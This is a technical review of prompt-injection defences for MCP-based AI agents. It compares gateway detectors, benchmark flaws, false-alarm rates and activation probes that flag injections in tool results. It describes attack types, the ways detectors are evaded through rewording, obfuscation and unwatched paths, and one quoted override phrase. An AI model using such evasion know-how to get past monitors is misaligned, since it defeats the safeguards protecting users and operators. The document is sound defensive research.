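An index above 0.25 counts as highly concentrated. However, 56 of the reachable servers came from Smithery and shared one domain, which suggests they were all on Cloudflare's network. If so, only nine of the 20 servers from the official registry were on it, and the index for those 20 would be about 0.275, just above the threshold.

A failure at a dominant network could make many tools unavailable at once. A hosting platform that controls access to many servers could also inspect tool definitions that outside scanners can't reach. Sohail dates the measurements to June 2025, but the cited scanner version is from 2026, so the figures may not describe servers in use today.

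### Which layer can address which risk

*Where Does MCP Security End?*, by Krakauer and Schaad (2026), assigns each risk in the OWASP MCP Top 10 to the layer best placed to address its cause. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks.

| Layer | Risks | Confidence in the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Exposed secrets, excessive permissions, weak authentication | High |
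| Server | Supply-chain tampering, command injection | Medium |
| Gateway | Missing audit records, shadow MCP servers | Medium |
| Neither: the protocol itself | Tool poisoning, intent flow subversion, context injection and over-sharing | Low |

Shadow MCP servers run without the organisation's approval. Intent flow subversion means diverting an agent from what the user wanted, as the GitHub issue did.

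Krakauer and Schaad base their confidence rating for each control on whether a test can prove that it works, whether an attacker can bypass it without exploiting a bug, whether it fails only against threats from outside its boundary, and whether rewording or obfuscation can defeat it. Checking whether a login token has expired gets a high rating because the outcome is predictable, while filtering text for injected instructions gets a low one because an attacker can keep changing the words.

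The framework was tried on a company's file-transfer server. The server's developers had wrapped content in markers showing its origin, to separate data from instructions. This failed because MCP could not carry or recognise these boundaries. The result is useful evidence about a server's limits, but it did not test what a gateway could do because the deployment had no MCP-specific gateway controls.

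Krakauer and Schaad assign tool poisoning to neither the server nor the gateway, partly because one server cannot inspect another's tool descriptions. A gateway in front of both servers can inspect and pin their descriptions. Under the same four questions, pinning would probably rate medium confidence. Its outcome is predictable, but it depends on the first review and covers only servers behind the gateway. Krakauer and Schaad's low rating for injections in tool results is consistent with how hard it is to recognise a polite request as an attack.

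Shadow servers are also harder for a gateway to detect than the table suggests. Krakauer and Schaad's gateway layer includes all the infrastructure around the servers, such as network monitoring. A proxy alone has no record of a server that an employee connected to directly.

### Measuring a gateway's coverage

To measure an MCP gateway's coverage, an operator needs a separate record of the outside texts that entered the model's context, which the host's log or a model gateway can provide. The operator can then count how many of those texts also appear in the MCP gateway's log.

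In an invented example, 1,000 outside texts reach a company's agents in a week. The MCP gateway receives 600, built-in tools supply 250, unwrapped local servers supply 100, and users paste in 50. The gateway's coverage is 60%. If 60 of its 600 items are images that the detector can't read, its usable coverage falls to 54%. Even if the detector catches 90% of the attacks it can read, it will catch only about half of all attacks:

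0.54 × 0.90 ≈ 0.49

This assumes that attacks are distributed like the rest of the text. An attacker who knows about the unwatched paths can use one, which would lower the overall detection rate.

A gateway might receive most incoming text but miss most attempts to send data out, because the agent uses a shell to send it. An operator who relies on restricting actions should therefore separately measure what share of publishing, sending and deleting actions the gateway can block. If the restrictions depend on earlier calls, the operator should also run known tasks in parallel and count how many calls the gateway assigns to the right task.

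The operator can look for unknown gaps by planting a different harmless phrase in a test issue, a web page, a local file and an image, then asking the agent to repeat what it reads. If the agent repeats a phrase that is missing from the gateway's log, the text arrived by another path or in a form the gateway couldn't read. The test is worth repeating after each update to the host, because a new built-in tool can open another path without any change to the gateway.

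## Whether published detection rates hold on real traffic

The coverage calculation used a detection rate of 90% for attacks the detector can read. Many published rates are that high, but they depend heavily on the test. Munirathinam tried prompt-shield's pattern rules on several public collections. The rules caught 978 of 1,000 attacks in LLMail-Inject, where most attacks directly tell the model to override its instructions. They caught only 1 of 60 in a collection from the company deepset, where most attacks are paraphrases. They also wrongly flagged 56 of 176 harmless tasks (32%) in AgentHarm, a benchmark for misuse of agents, but none of deepset's 56 harmless prompts.

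A detector that scores perfectly on one test can also fail on a new one. Munirathinam's writing-style detector made no errors on 80 documents that he had built knowing what the detector measures. On the 50 business documents he generated later, it caught none of the 30 injections by itself.

### The CASCADE audit

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited their own system, CASCADE, one decision at a time to examine how such figures arise. Like MCP-Guard, CASCADE combines pattern rules, an embedding model and a reviewing language model. It can allow a text, block it, or refer it to a person.

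Three configurations processed the same 5,000 texts. The first used pattern rules alone, which can only allow or block a text. The second, the pipeline, also compared each text with 565 reference examples and combined the scores. The third added a review by Llama 3, running on the same computer.

| Outcome | Rules alone | Pipeline | Pipeline with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked | 2,124 | 28 | 1,471 |
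| Attacks referred | 0 | 3,269 | 1,826 |
| Attacks allowed | 1,355 | 182 | 182 |
| Harmless texts blocked | 92 | 23 | 72 |
| Harmless texts referred | 0 | 155 | 106 |
| Harmless texts allowed | 1,429 | 1,343 | 1,343 |

The pipeline's detection and false-positive rates depend on whether a referral counts as an alarm. If it does, the rates are 94.8% and 11.7%. If only blocking counts, they are 0.8% and 1.5%. Both pairs are correct, but combining the 94.8% detection rate with the 1.5% false-positive rate would make the detector look far better than either pair does.

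Neither pair shows that the pipeline referred 68.5% of all texts to a person. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş say that rate would rule it out for most deployments. However, 70% of their texts were attacks, and a real gateway should receive far fewer. The pipeline referred about 10% of harmless texts (155 of 1,521), which is a better guide to the reviewers' workload on ordinary traffic but would still leave them a lot to read.

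#### Wrappers that gave away the label

Of the 5,000 texts, 65.6% consisted of another text inside one of five fixed wrappers that imitated a tool call. Four wrappers appeared only around attacks, and the fifth only around harmless texts. The attack wrappers also contained suspicious phrases of their own, such as "policy override accepted".

A rule that checked only the wrapper would have caught 72.8% of all attacks with no false alarms. CASCADE's 93 patterns, tested alone, caught 61.1% and raised some false alarms. A high score on this collection therefore doesn't show that a detector recognized the attack inside the wrapper.

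Because most of the wrapped texts also appeared without a wrapper, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş could compare the pipeline's decisions on the same words:

| Text | Pairs | Flagged without wrapper | Flagged with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 747 | 21.2% | 3.2% |
| Attack | 2,493 | 86.0% | 98.0% |

The wrappers made the pipeline look better on both attacks and harmless texts. On the 1,255 distinct texts without wrappers, it caught 85.8% of attacks and flagged 21.1% of harmless texts, nearly twice the overall false-positive rate.

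Even those figures probably overstate how well the system detects attacks. The developers had tuned the system on the same collection, and 412 of the 561 distinct reference examples also appeared in it word for word. Among attacks without wrappers, the pipeline caught 92% of those that matched a reference example and 83% of the others. The harmless texts also represent MCP traffic poorly, because they include general questions such as how to repair a cracked pipe.

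MCP-Guard's test may have a similar weakness, because Xing and colleagues took their harmless descriptions and their attacks from different sources. The classifier could have learned differences between the sources as well as signs of an attack. Comparing it with a rule based only on formatting would help show whether it did.

#### What had actually run

The records also contradicted the developers' description of CASCADE. The rules inside the pipeline differed from the rules tested alone. The pipeline's rules flagged 53% of harmless texts, and much of the later stages' work was clearing those false alarms. The gap between the first two columns of the outcome table therefore can't measure what the embedding comparison adds.

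The pipeline was supposed to block any text whose score reached a threshold, but this rule blocked 24 attacks among the first 48 texts and nothing afterwards, because a calibration component changed the thresholds after a warm-up period. Twelve of the blocked attacks reappeared later in the run, and the pipeline referred them instead of blocking them.

An output filter blocked the other 27 texts, 23 of which were harmless, including a question about resetting a forgotten password. The filter was meant to look for leaked credentials in responses, but the test contained no responses, so the software gave it the first 100 characters of each input. The 1.5% false-positive rate therefore measures how a keyword filter behaves on the wrong input, and is almost no evidence of how well CASCADE recognises attacks.

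#### The language-model review

Llama 3 reviewed 1,628 of the texts and took about 2.5 seconds for each, which lowered the average rate from 84 texts per second to 1.2. If blocking and referral both count as alarms, the review changed none of the 5,000 results. It turned 1,492 referrals into blocks, 1,443 of them correctly, which cut the number of texts waiting for human review from 3,424 to 1,932.

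In the review, Llama 3 classified 90 of the referred texts as not malicious, but the policy stage kept all 90 in the queue. Releasing them would have removed 57 false positives but let through 33 attacks. Whether that would be better depends on how much harm a missed attack would do. Llama 3 also gave different verdicts on identical texts in 23 of 360 groups.

These faults come from a single system and may not be typical. But Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found them only because they recorded every decision. The first version of their preprint had reported the results of the rules alone as those of the complete system.

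### Why published defences cannot be ranked

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also compared the published evaluations of six other MCP defences, including MCP-Guard and MindGuard, which were mentioned earlier. MCPShield, which is unrelated to the scanner MCP-Shield, uses a language model to assess a tool before, during and after use. MCP Guardian adds login checks, rate limits and pattern rules. Jamshidi and colleagues combine signed tool descriptions with language-model checks, and Siameh and colleagues test security settings one at a time.

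| Defence | Tested on | Harmless items stopped or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MCPShield | 76 malicious servers, with six models | 2.4–29.4% on benign servers, depending on the model |
| MCP Guardian | One server, in selected scenarios | Not reported |
| MindGuard | Poisoned and clean tool calls, in seven model configurations | 0.9% at the highlighted threshold, 0.5–38.9% across thresholds |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | More than 1,800 synthetic runs | 3–10% depending on the model, 21.6% with every protection on |
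| Siameh and colleagues | 15 servers | Not reported for the defence |
| MCP-Guard | 5,258 attacks and harmless tool descriptions | Not reported, but about 16.5% on average from the published results |

MindGuard's 0.9% false alarm rate is a share of tool calls made by one model, while MCP-Guard's 16.5% is a share of tool descriptions. The rates therefore don't show which system would raise fewer false alarms on the same traffic.

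Published figures also depend on whether a paper reports its best result or its average. Siameh and colleagues claim up to 94% fewer successful attacks in their abstract, but the average reductions in their table are 37 to 51%. Jamshidi and colleagues report the effect of their protections on ordinary work more fully than most. Task success fell from 93.5% to 78.4% with the complete set. An earlier version of their paper mistakenly listed figures above 90% under the heading for false positives.

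A paper's claims about a defence can also change between versions. In 2025, the MCP-Guard paper claimed that the defence's reviewing model minimises false positives. That claim does not appear in the abstract of the peer-reviewed version, which Xing and colleagues published in July 2026.

### Fifteen detectors on the same tool results

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared fifteen detectors that a gateway might use to scan tool results. Liu tested them all on AgentDojo and on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Both benchmarks supply the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model, which produced 339 harmless results from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench. Liu then planted attacks in the data, repeated the calls, and labelled a result as injected if it differed from the clean version.

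At their default settings, the detectors flagged from none to over 90% of the harmless results. PIGuard gave its highest suspicion score to a message that read "Password updated". ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of ordinary emails, but 30% of AgentDojo's tool results and 67% of τ-bench's.

The table shows false positives at the default settings. For the detection rates, Liu adjusted the thresholds on each test to give a 1% false-positive rate. BIPIA is an older injection benchmark that uses emails, tables and code.

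| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
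| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

One false alarm can stop a whole task, and an AgentDojo task has three or four results on average, so the share of tasks stopped is higher than the share of results flagged. This probably explains why PIGuard lowered task completion so much in the AgentSys comparison.

A detector's rank on one benchmark did little to predict its rank on another. PIGuard was the best of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and nearly the worst on AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of text inside tool results. Training on the wording of those attacks didn't help PIGuard when the surrounding text was new. It caught 52% of the tool results containing them and 56% of the tool results containing attacks that weren't in its training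 data.

False positives were more predictable. Detectors that often flagged harmless results on AgentDojo tended to do so on τ-bench too. Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on injections planted in documents and tool responses, did best on both agent benchmarks. Liu searched five of its training datasets and found none of the benchmarks' attacks in them.

This is the best evidence that a text detector can work on tool results, and it suggests that gateway makers should train on text in the same form as their traffic. But Liu's data came from tidy simulated databases, and he chose each 1% threshold using the same harmless tool results he tested it on. An operator would have to choose the threshold in advance.

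### False alarms when attacks are rare

A false-positive rate of 1% may still be too high. Suppose that a gateway checks 10,000 tool results and 10 of them contain injections. MCP-Guard's average rates, 98.5% detection and 16.5% false positives, would give:

true alarms = 10 × 0.985 ≈ 10

false alarms = 9,990 × 0.165 ≈ 1,650

Only about one alarm in 170 would be real. This figure is calculated rather than measured in the field, using rates from a test on tool descriptions for tool results. The 10 injections are an assumption.

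For half the alarms to be true, the gateway could raise only about 10 false ones:

false-positive rate = 10 / 9,990 ≈ 0.1%

If only one result in 10,000 contained an injection, the rate would have to be about 0.01%. The same calculation for other published results gives the following numbers, again with 10 injections in 10,000 results:

| Detector and test | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms |
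|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Guard, average of eight reviewing models | 16.5% | 10 | 1,650 |
| CASCADE pipeline, counting referrals | 11.7% | 9 | 1,170 |
| MCP-Guard with Llama 3 8B | 5.8% | 10 | 580 |
| MCP-Guard, rules and classifier only | 2.7% | 9 | 270 |
| Horizon-Labs on AgentDojo | 1.0% | 8 | 100 |
| MCP-Scan | 0.16% | 9 | 16 |

The rows show that small differences in the false-positive rate matter a lot, but they can't be used to rank the detectors because they come from different tests. MCP-Scan comes close to the target, but its rate is based on a single false alarm among 621 tool descriptions. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 0.9%, or 3 to 90 false alarms per 10,000.

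In the test, 95% of the texts that CASCADE's review blocked were attacks, mainly because most of the texts tested were attacks. At the same error rates on traffic like this, it would block about four of the 10 injections and about 470 harmless results.

The smaller version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,872 harmless results in Liu's two agent benchmarks. This is consistent with a false-positive rate low enough for automatic blocking, but many of the results were similar, so they are weaker evidence than 1,872 distinct results would be. At the same setting, the model caught at most about 61% of the planted attacks.

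### The missing field data

There appears to be no published measurement from 2026 of how often gateways raise false alarms on ordinary MCP traffic. Gateway vendors could presumably count alarms in their customers' logs, but they would need people to check which ones were real. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested live MCP servers on the public internet for vulnerabilities, but it did not measure how a detector handles their normal output.

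*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector for attacks through an agent's stored memory. The detector's original false-positive rate was measured on sessions that contained an attack the agent had resisted. The follow-up used harmless sessions, in which agents looked up facts such as meeting times and emailed their team. The detector flagged every session in which the agent consulted its memory before sending the email, because it could not distinguish that from data theft. Several current models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, normally consult memory before sending the email.

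### How defenders can live with false alarms

A gateway could refer flagged results to a person, as CASCADE does, and block nothing on its own. But at CASCADE's false-alarm rate, 10,000 tool results would produce about 1,000 referrals. At a minute each, reviewing them would take about 17 hours and find at most 10 attacks. Anthropic's experience with permission prompts suggests that the reviewer would stop paying close attention long before the end.

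Setting a separate threshold for each tool is more promising. A stranger can insert text much more easily into the output of a tool that returns public issues than into that of a tool that only confirms a password change. Suppose that 8,000 of the 10,000 results come from tools whose output no outsider can influence. If the gateway doesn't scan those results for injections, MCP-Guard's 1,650 false alarms fall to about 330, and the gateway still checks every result that could contain an attack.

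An operator may misjudge which tools are safe. For example, Liu planted his τ-bench attacks in product names, which a shop might treat as its own data even when outside sellers write them.

Operators can also reduce false alarms by labelling the detector's input with its source. The Sheltron detector flagged 86% of τ-bench's harmless results when Liu gave their source as "other", but 4% when he labelled them as tool results. A gateway can supply this label because it already has the message type. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's results lowered PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20% to 7% and left detection almost unchanged. Neither change is a complete solution, because PIGuard still caught only 3% of AgentDojo's attacks once Liu set its threshold for 1% false positives.

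Finally, the gateway could pass a flagged result on with a warning instead of blocking it, so that a false alarm only adds a few words to what the agent reads. But a warning helps only if the model acts on it, and Qwen3-8B often identified a risk without taking any defensive action.

A better response would be to restrict what the agent may do after an alarm. In the repository case, the gateway could respond to a suspicious issue by requiring the developer to confirm anything the agent publishes for the rest of the task. If the agent tried to publish after one in 50 false alarms, MCP-Guard's 1,650 false alarms would lead to only 33 unnecessary confirmations. The one-in-50 rate is invented, but any agent that reads much more than it publishes would need far fewer confirmations than there are false alarms. A detector too noisy to block results could therefore still be useful, provided that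 the gateway can link the alarm to the later call.

### A test on real traffic

To find out whether published rates hold, several organisations would have to record the tool results that pass through their gateways over a few weeks. Detectors would score each result without blocking anything. Researchers would set every threshold beforehand, using earlier traffic, and could run the test inside each organisation so that only the counts left the organisation.

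Reviewers would then check all the alarms and a random sample of the results that raised none, since real traffic may contain attacks that nobody has noticed. This would give the false-positive rate for each kind of tool and the share of tasks that blocking would have interrupted. The sample has to be large, because even zero false alarms on 3,000 independent harmless results would only just establish, with 95% confidence, that the false-positive rate was below 0.1%.

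To measure the detection rate, the researchers would plant injections in copies of the same results. They would put each attack in many kinds of result and put harmless additions in the same places, so that formatting did not reveal which results contained attacks. To check this, they would test whether a simple rule that read only the formatting could identify the attacks. The attacks should include polite requests like the one in the GitHub issue, and some should come from people with no connection to the detectors' makers.

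The test report should state how many results each detector allowed, referred and blocked, and how long people spent reviewing the referrals. A detector that caught most of the planted attacks with a false-positive rate near 0.1% would justify automatic blocking, at least against attackers who don't adapt to it. If the detector could catch them only with a false-positive rate of several percent, operators could still use its alarms to trigger confirmations, but not to decide which results an agent may read.

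## Whether internal states reveal more than the text does

In principle, a model's activations contain nothing that an observer couldn't work out from the model's input and its weights, the fixed numbers that training produces. The model computes its activations h from the whole input x and the weights W. Any detector g that reads the activations is therefore also a function of the input and the weights:

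h = f(x, W), so g(h) = g(f(x, W))

Someone who has the model's weights and its input text can run a copy of the model on that text and attach the same probe. Most agents also choose their words partly at random, so a model given the same input twice may obey an injected instruction the first time and refuse it the second. Even with the activations, an observer can only estimate how often the model would obey, not predict the random choice on a given attempt.

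An ordinary MCP gateway can't inspect the model's internal states. It receives only part of the model's input, and it has no access to the weights if the model is closed. Two models can respond differently to the same GitHub issue, but a classifier that reads only the issue gives it the same score for both. Several studies from 2026 offer evidence on how much this limits detection in practice.

### The AgentDojo test environment

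Most of these studies use AgentDojo, the benchmark Costa and colleagues used to test FIDES. AgentDojo has four simulated applications, each with its own tools, user tasks such as paying a bill, and attacker tasks such as sending money to a particular account.

Each AgentDojo test run pairs one user task with one attacker task, and there are 629 pairs. The planted attack follows one of several templates. Some put a short phrase such as "TODO:" before the attacker's task. Another puts the task in a formatted block addressed to the agent and signed with the user's name. Software then checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's task.

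Because the data is artificial, researchers can run the same task with and without an attack and compare the two. But Kale and Vishwanath (2026) point out in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* that the attacks arrive at predictable moments and repeatedly use the same attacker's bank account or email address. A detector could learn either pattern without learning to recognise an injection.

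### Exposure without commitment

Sinha tested whether a probe can detect when an agent is about to obey an injected instruction. He ran Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on AgentDojo's office tasks. He paired each of 40 user tasks with six attacker tasks to make 240 attacked cases, and used the same 40 user tasks without an attack as clean cases. In one attacked case, the user asks when the next yoga class is, and the calendar contains an instruction to send an email first.

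Sinha labelled a case unsafe if the model's next tool call named a tool that served the attacker's task, such as the one for sending email. By this rule, 141 attacked cases were unsafe and 99 were safe.

Sinha first trained a probe to separate the unsafe cases from all the rest, both attacked-but-safe and clean. The probe detected exposure perfectly, ranking every attacked-but-safe case above every clean one (AUROC 1.000). But its AUROC was only 0.629 for commitment, that is, for telling which attacked cases turned unsafe, and 0.672 when he used only the two steps before the model wrote its call. As an early alarm, the probe flagged all 141 unsafe cases, all 99 attacked-but-safe cases and 18 of the 40 clean ones.

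Sinha then retrained the probe on attacked cases alone, so that detecting the presence of an attack could no longer improve its score. The AUROC for commitment, measured before the model wrote its call, rose from 0.672 to 0.853. Part of the gain came from switching to logistic regression, which learns a weight for each activation. With the original type of probe, which compares a case with the average of each group, the AUROC rose to 0.763.

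A classifier that used only the prompt's text did just as well as the activations, scoring 0.855. It counts words and two-word phrases, giving less weight to those that appear in most prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs about 0.05 either way. A cruder text classifier scored 0.793, so comparing the activations with that one alone would have wrongly suggested that they had an advantage.

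Sinha repeated the experiment on two other small models, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. The table gives AUROCs for commitment after retraining. For the "new tasks" columns, he tested each classifier only on user tasks left out of its training, so it could not score well by recognising the task.

| Model | Attacked cases (unsafe) | Probe | Text classifier | Probe, new tasks | Text classifier, new tasks |
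|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 240 (141) | 0.853 | 0.855 | 0.795 | 0.780 |
| Mistral-7B | 480 (167) | 0.896 | 0.945 | 0.856 | 0.806 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 480 (201) | 0.912 | 0.921 | 0.905 | 0.905 |

The text classifier equals or beats the probe on familiar tasks. On new tasks the probe leads clearly only on Mistral.

With the first, mixed way of training, the probe on OLMo learned both exposure (AUROC 0.957) and commitment (0.785). The probe on Mistral learned commitment (0.835) but ranked exposure backwards (0.282), usually scoring attacked-but-safe cases lower than clean ones. Most of Mistral's "safe" training examples were attacks it had resisted, which probably taught the probe to treat signs of a resisted attack as evidence of safety. An operator therefore can't tell from a high AUROC whether a probe trained this way detects exposure or commitment.

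On exposure, the activation probe scored 1.000, while the two text classifiers scored 0.908 and 0.790. Qwen scored 0.985 when Sinha gave it the same text and asked how likely it was to contain an injection. A gateway can run a model of that size, so the classifiers' lower scores reflect the weakness of counting words more than a limit on what a gateway can detect from text.

Asking the model was much less useful for commitment. When Sinha had Qwen estimate whether it would comply, its estimates scored 0.615. He also used a second model to translate Qwen's activations into English, but a classifier trained on single translations scored only 0.570. The translations of the yoga cases included trades and harvesting errors that appeared nowhere in the task or the attack.

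The two best detectors were both imprecise. At a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe cases, the probe also flagged 34% of the attacked-but-safe cases, and the text classifier flagged 39%. An operator might not mind these alarms, because the attacks were real. The rate of false alarms on clean traffic matters more, but Sinha did not measure it for these detectors.

The tool policy caught every unsafe call once the call was visible, because Sinha defined an unsafe case by the name of the tool. A real gateway doesn't know in advance which tools an attacker wants to use. But it does receive each call before the server runs it, so a warning two steps earlier adds little for actions that a policy can recognise and block.

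### Internal signals and successful attacks

Published detectors also differ in whether they detect exposure or commitment. Gupta and Tembey tested three internal signals besides the role probe and Attention Tracker. PIShield is a probe trained to separate injected prompts from clean ones, J-Lens translates activations into words that the model may be about to use, and the third is adapted from Dong and colleagues' exposure probe. The table gives the AUROCs of these three and Attention Tracker, separately for attacks that the models followed and attacks that they resisted.

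| Method | Qwen3.6-35B: followed | Qwen3.6-35B: resisted | Gemma-4-26B: followed | Gemma-4-26B: resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

PIShield is best at detecting attacks that fail. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model can easily recognise and reject a blatant injection, whereas a subtle one leaves a weaker trace and influences the model more. Attention Tracker, by contrast, is best at detecting attacks that succeed, probably because a model has to draw on the untrusted text to follow it.

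In BASIS, a study of six models by Qin and colleagues, a probe scored 1.000 at detecting whether an injection was present. The same probe scored 0.707 at predicting which injections would succeed, while a probe trained on successes scored 0.953.

These comparisons show that the choice of internal signal matters, but they don't show that the signal has to be internal. Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that the attacks the models followed differed in wording, length and source from those they resisted. A text classifier might have picked up the same differences. Gupta and Tembey had also strengthened some attacks until the models followed them, replacing 53 attacks for Qwen and 234 for Gemma.

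Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, offer a reason why exposure to an injection is so much easier to detect than obedience to it. They gave Qwen3-4B the role of a customer service agent and sent it queries, some of which told it to abandon that role. A probe could separate attacks from harmless questions with at least 80% accuracy at each of the model's 36 layers. To find which layers determine whether the model obeys, they replaced one layer's activations in runs where it obeyed with the average from runs where it resisted. This had little effect up to layer 18, but at layer 24 it turned about nine in ten obedient runs into refusals. Four other models showed the same late rise.

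When attackers swapped letters for digits, performance fell more for detectors on early layers than for one on a late layer. This gives the late-layer detector an advantage over naive pattern matching, although a gateway can undo simple substitutions before it scans.

However, these attacks came in the user's message. When Wen and colleagues put the instructions inside retrieved documents, as an attacker using MCP would, replacing the activations with the average from resistant runs did no better than replacing them with random noise. They think the variety of topics in the documents diluted the average.

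### What a near-perfect exposure score can hide

The broadest evidence on exposure comes from an August 2026 study by Dong and colleagues. They trained linear probes on eight open models, from Qwen3.5-2B to the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi-K3. Each probe used the activations just before the model began its reply to predict whether the latest tool result contained an injection. In the hardest test, where the applications, attack templates and system prompts were all absent from training, AUROCs ranged from 0.934 to 0.979, with Kimi-K3 at 0.977. These figures are slightly inflated because each comes from the layer that did best on that same test.

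The probes also withstood some adaptive attacks. Dong and colleagues had a language model rewrite injections until the agent obeyed them, and the existing probes still scored 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B. However, the injections were rewritten to fool the agent, not the probes.

They then used the probe to trigger a defence. When the probe's score passed 0.5, software inserted a short passage about injections at the start of the model's private reasoning. For comparison, they also tried a method that needs no detector, adding a safety reminder to every tool result. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded in the hardest banking and travel settings.

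| Model | No defence | Reminder in every tool result | Reasoning triggered by probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 18.2% | 2.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 44.0% | 15.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% | 7.6% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7% | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The probe-triggered defence helped most on the smaller models. On the two largest models, the reminder worked almost as well, and an MCP gateway could add that reminder.

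A high exposure score may not come entirely from the injection itself. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, June 2026) examined a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads screenshots of web pages. Attackers' instructions appeared in a banner on the page, and the probe separated attacked pages from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. When gibberish of the same length replaced the words in the banner, the AUROC against clean pages was still 0.998, and the probe could not tell the gibberish from the attack (0.489). It was somewhat better at telling the attack from a harmless instruction in the same banner (0.718), so the meaning of the words may have had some effect.

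For injections in text, detection using four simple numbers about each step got a perfect score and beat the probe. One was the difference in length between the attacked prompt and its clean copy, which can't be measured in real use because nobody has the clean copy. The test covered only 20 browsing sessions and one model, and Li and colleagues present the result as a warning about method.

Kale and Vishwanath checked for the same weakness on a larger scale, with six open models and about 23,000 AgentDojo runs per model. They trained probes by Dong and colleagues' method, in which the negative examples are other moments in attacked runs. They then built a classifier that used only seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of the prompt and the tool outputs. It scored between 0.91 and 0.98, close to the probes' 0.97 to 1.00.

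To find out what the probes had learned, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with three harmless versions of the same moment. The clean twin omits the injection, the look-alike has a harmless notice in the attack's formatting, and the third version contains an ordinary instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. They also trained new probes with clean runs and look-alikes among the negative examples. The table shows the median share of items flagged across the six models at the default threshold.

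| Item | Standard probe, familiar applications | New probe, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | New probe, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack without formatting | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The standard probe would be unusable at that threshold because it flagged nine in ten ordinary instructions addressed to people, which are common in real emails and bug reports. Training on better examples removed most of the false alarms, but in new applications the new probe missed 42% of the attacks that had no special formatting. The polite GitHub issue had no special formatting either.

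The standard probes had still learned something about injections, since they ranked attacks above their clean counterparts with a median AUROC of 0.87 in familiar applications. The new probes reached 0.98. Whether a detector reads activations or text, a buyer should ask which harmless items it was tested on.

### A text filter on the tool result alone

Kale and Vishwanath also trained a word-frequency classifier on only the latest tool output. An MCP gateway has access to this text, so their comparison is more relevant to gateways than Sinha's, whose text classifier used the prompt.

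Trained on the same improved examples, the text filter separated AgentDojo's attacks from their clean twins at least as well as the probe did, and it flagged only 4% of look-alikes in familiar applications. It did worse than the probe on attacks without formatting. Attacker accounts recur in the familiar applications, which may have helped both detectors, and a filter that counts words can easily pick up on such repetition.

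The largest difference appeared when the detectors moved to applications they had not trained on. Kale and Vishwanath set each threshold to flag 1% of normal tool outputs, using normal outputs either from the training applications or from the new one. They then counted how many successful attacks each detector flagged in the new application:

| Source of the threshold | Probe | Text filter |
|---|---|---|
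| Training applications | 82% | 38% |
| The new application's own traffic | 74% | 87% |

With the old threshold, the text filter missed most successful attacks. After recalibration, it did better than the probe. Recalibrating requires normal traffic, which a gateway already handles, but no examples of attacks. The gateway would have to recalibrate for each new server, and perhaps whenever a tool's output changed form.

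Sinha's results on unfamiliar attacks were also mixed. He trained detectors for commitment on one template in the office tasks, then tested how well they predicted which attacks would succeed with four other templates and in the travel application.

| Detector | Other templates (33 of 160 unsafe) | Travel (15 of 140 unsafe) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple probe, by group averages | 0.756 | 0.837 |
| Logistic probe | 0.572 | 0.684 |
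| Word-frequency classifier | 0.794 | 0.717 |

The logistic probe, which had matched the text classifier on familiar attacks, fell close to chance on the new templates. The simple probe held up better, but Sinha chose it as his main detector only after he had these results. When he pooled the two tests, the simple probe scored 0.724 and the text classifier 0.723. There were too few unsafe cases to establish whether activations or text transfers better.

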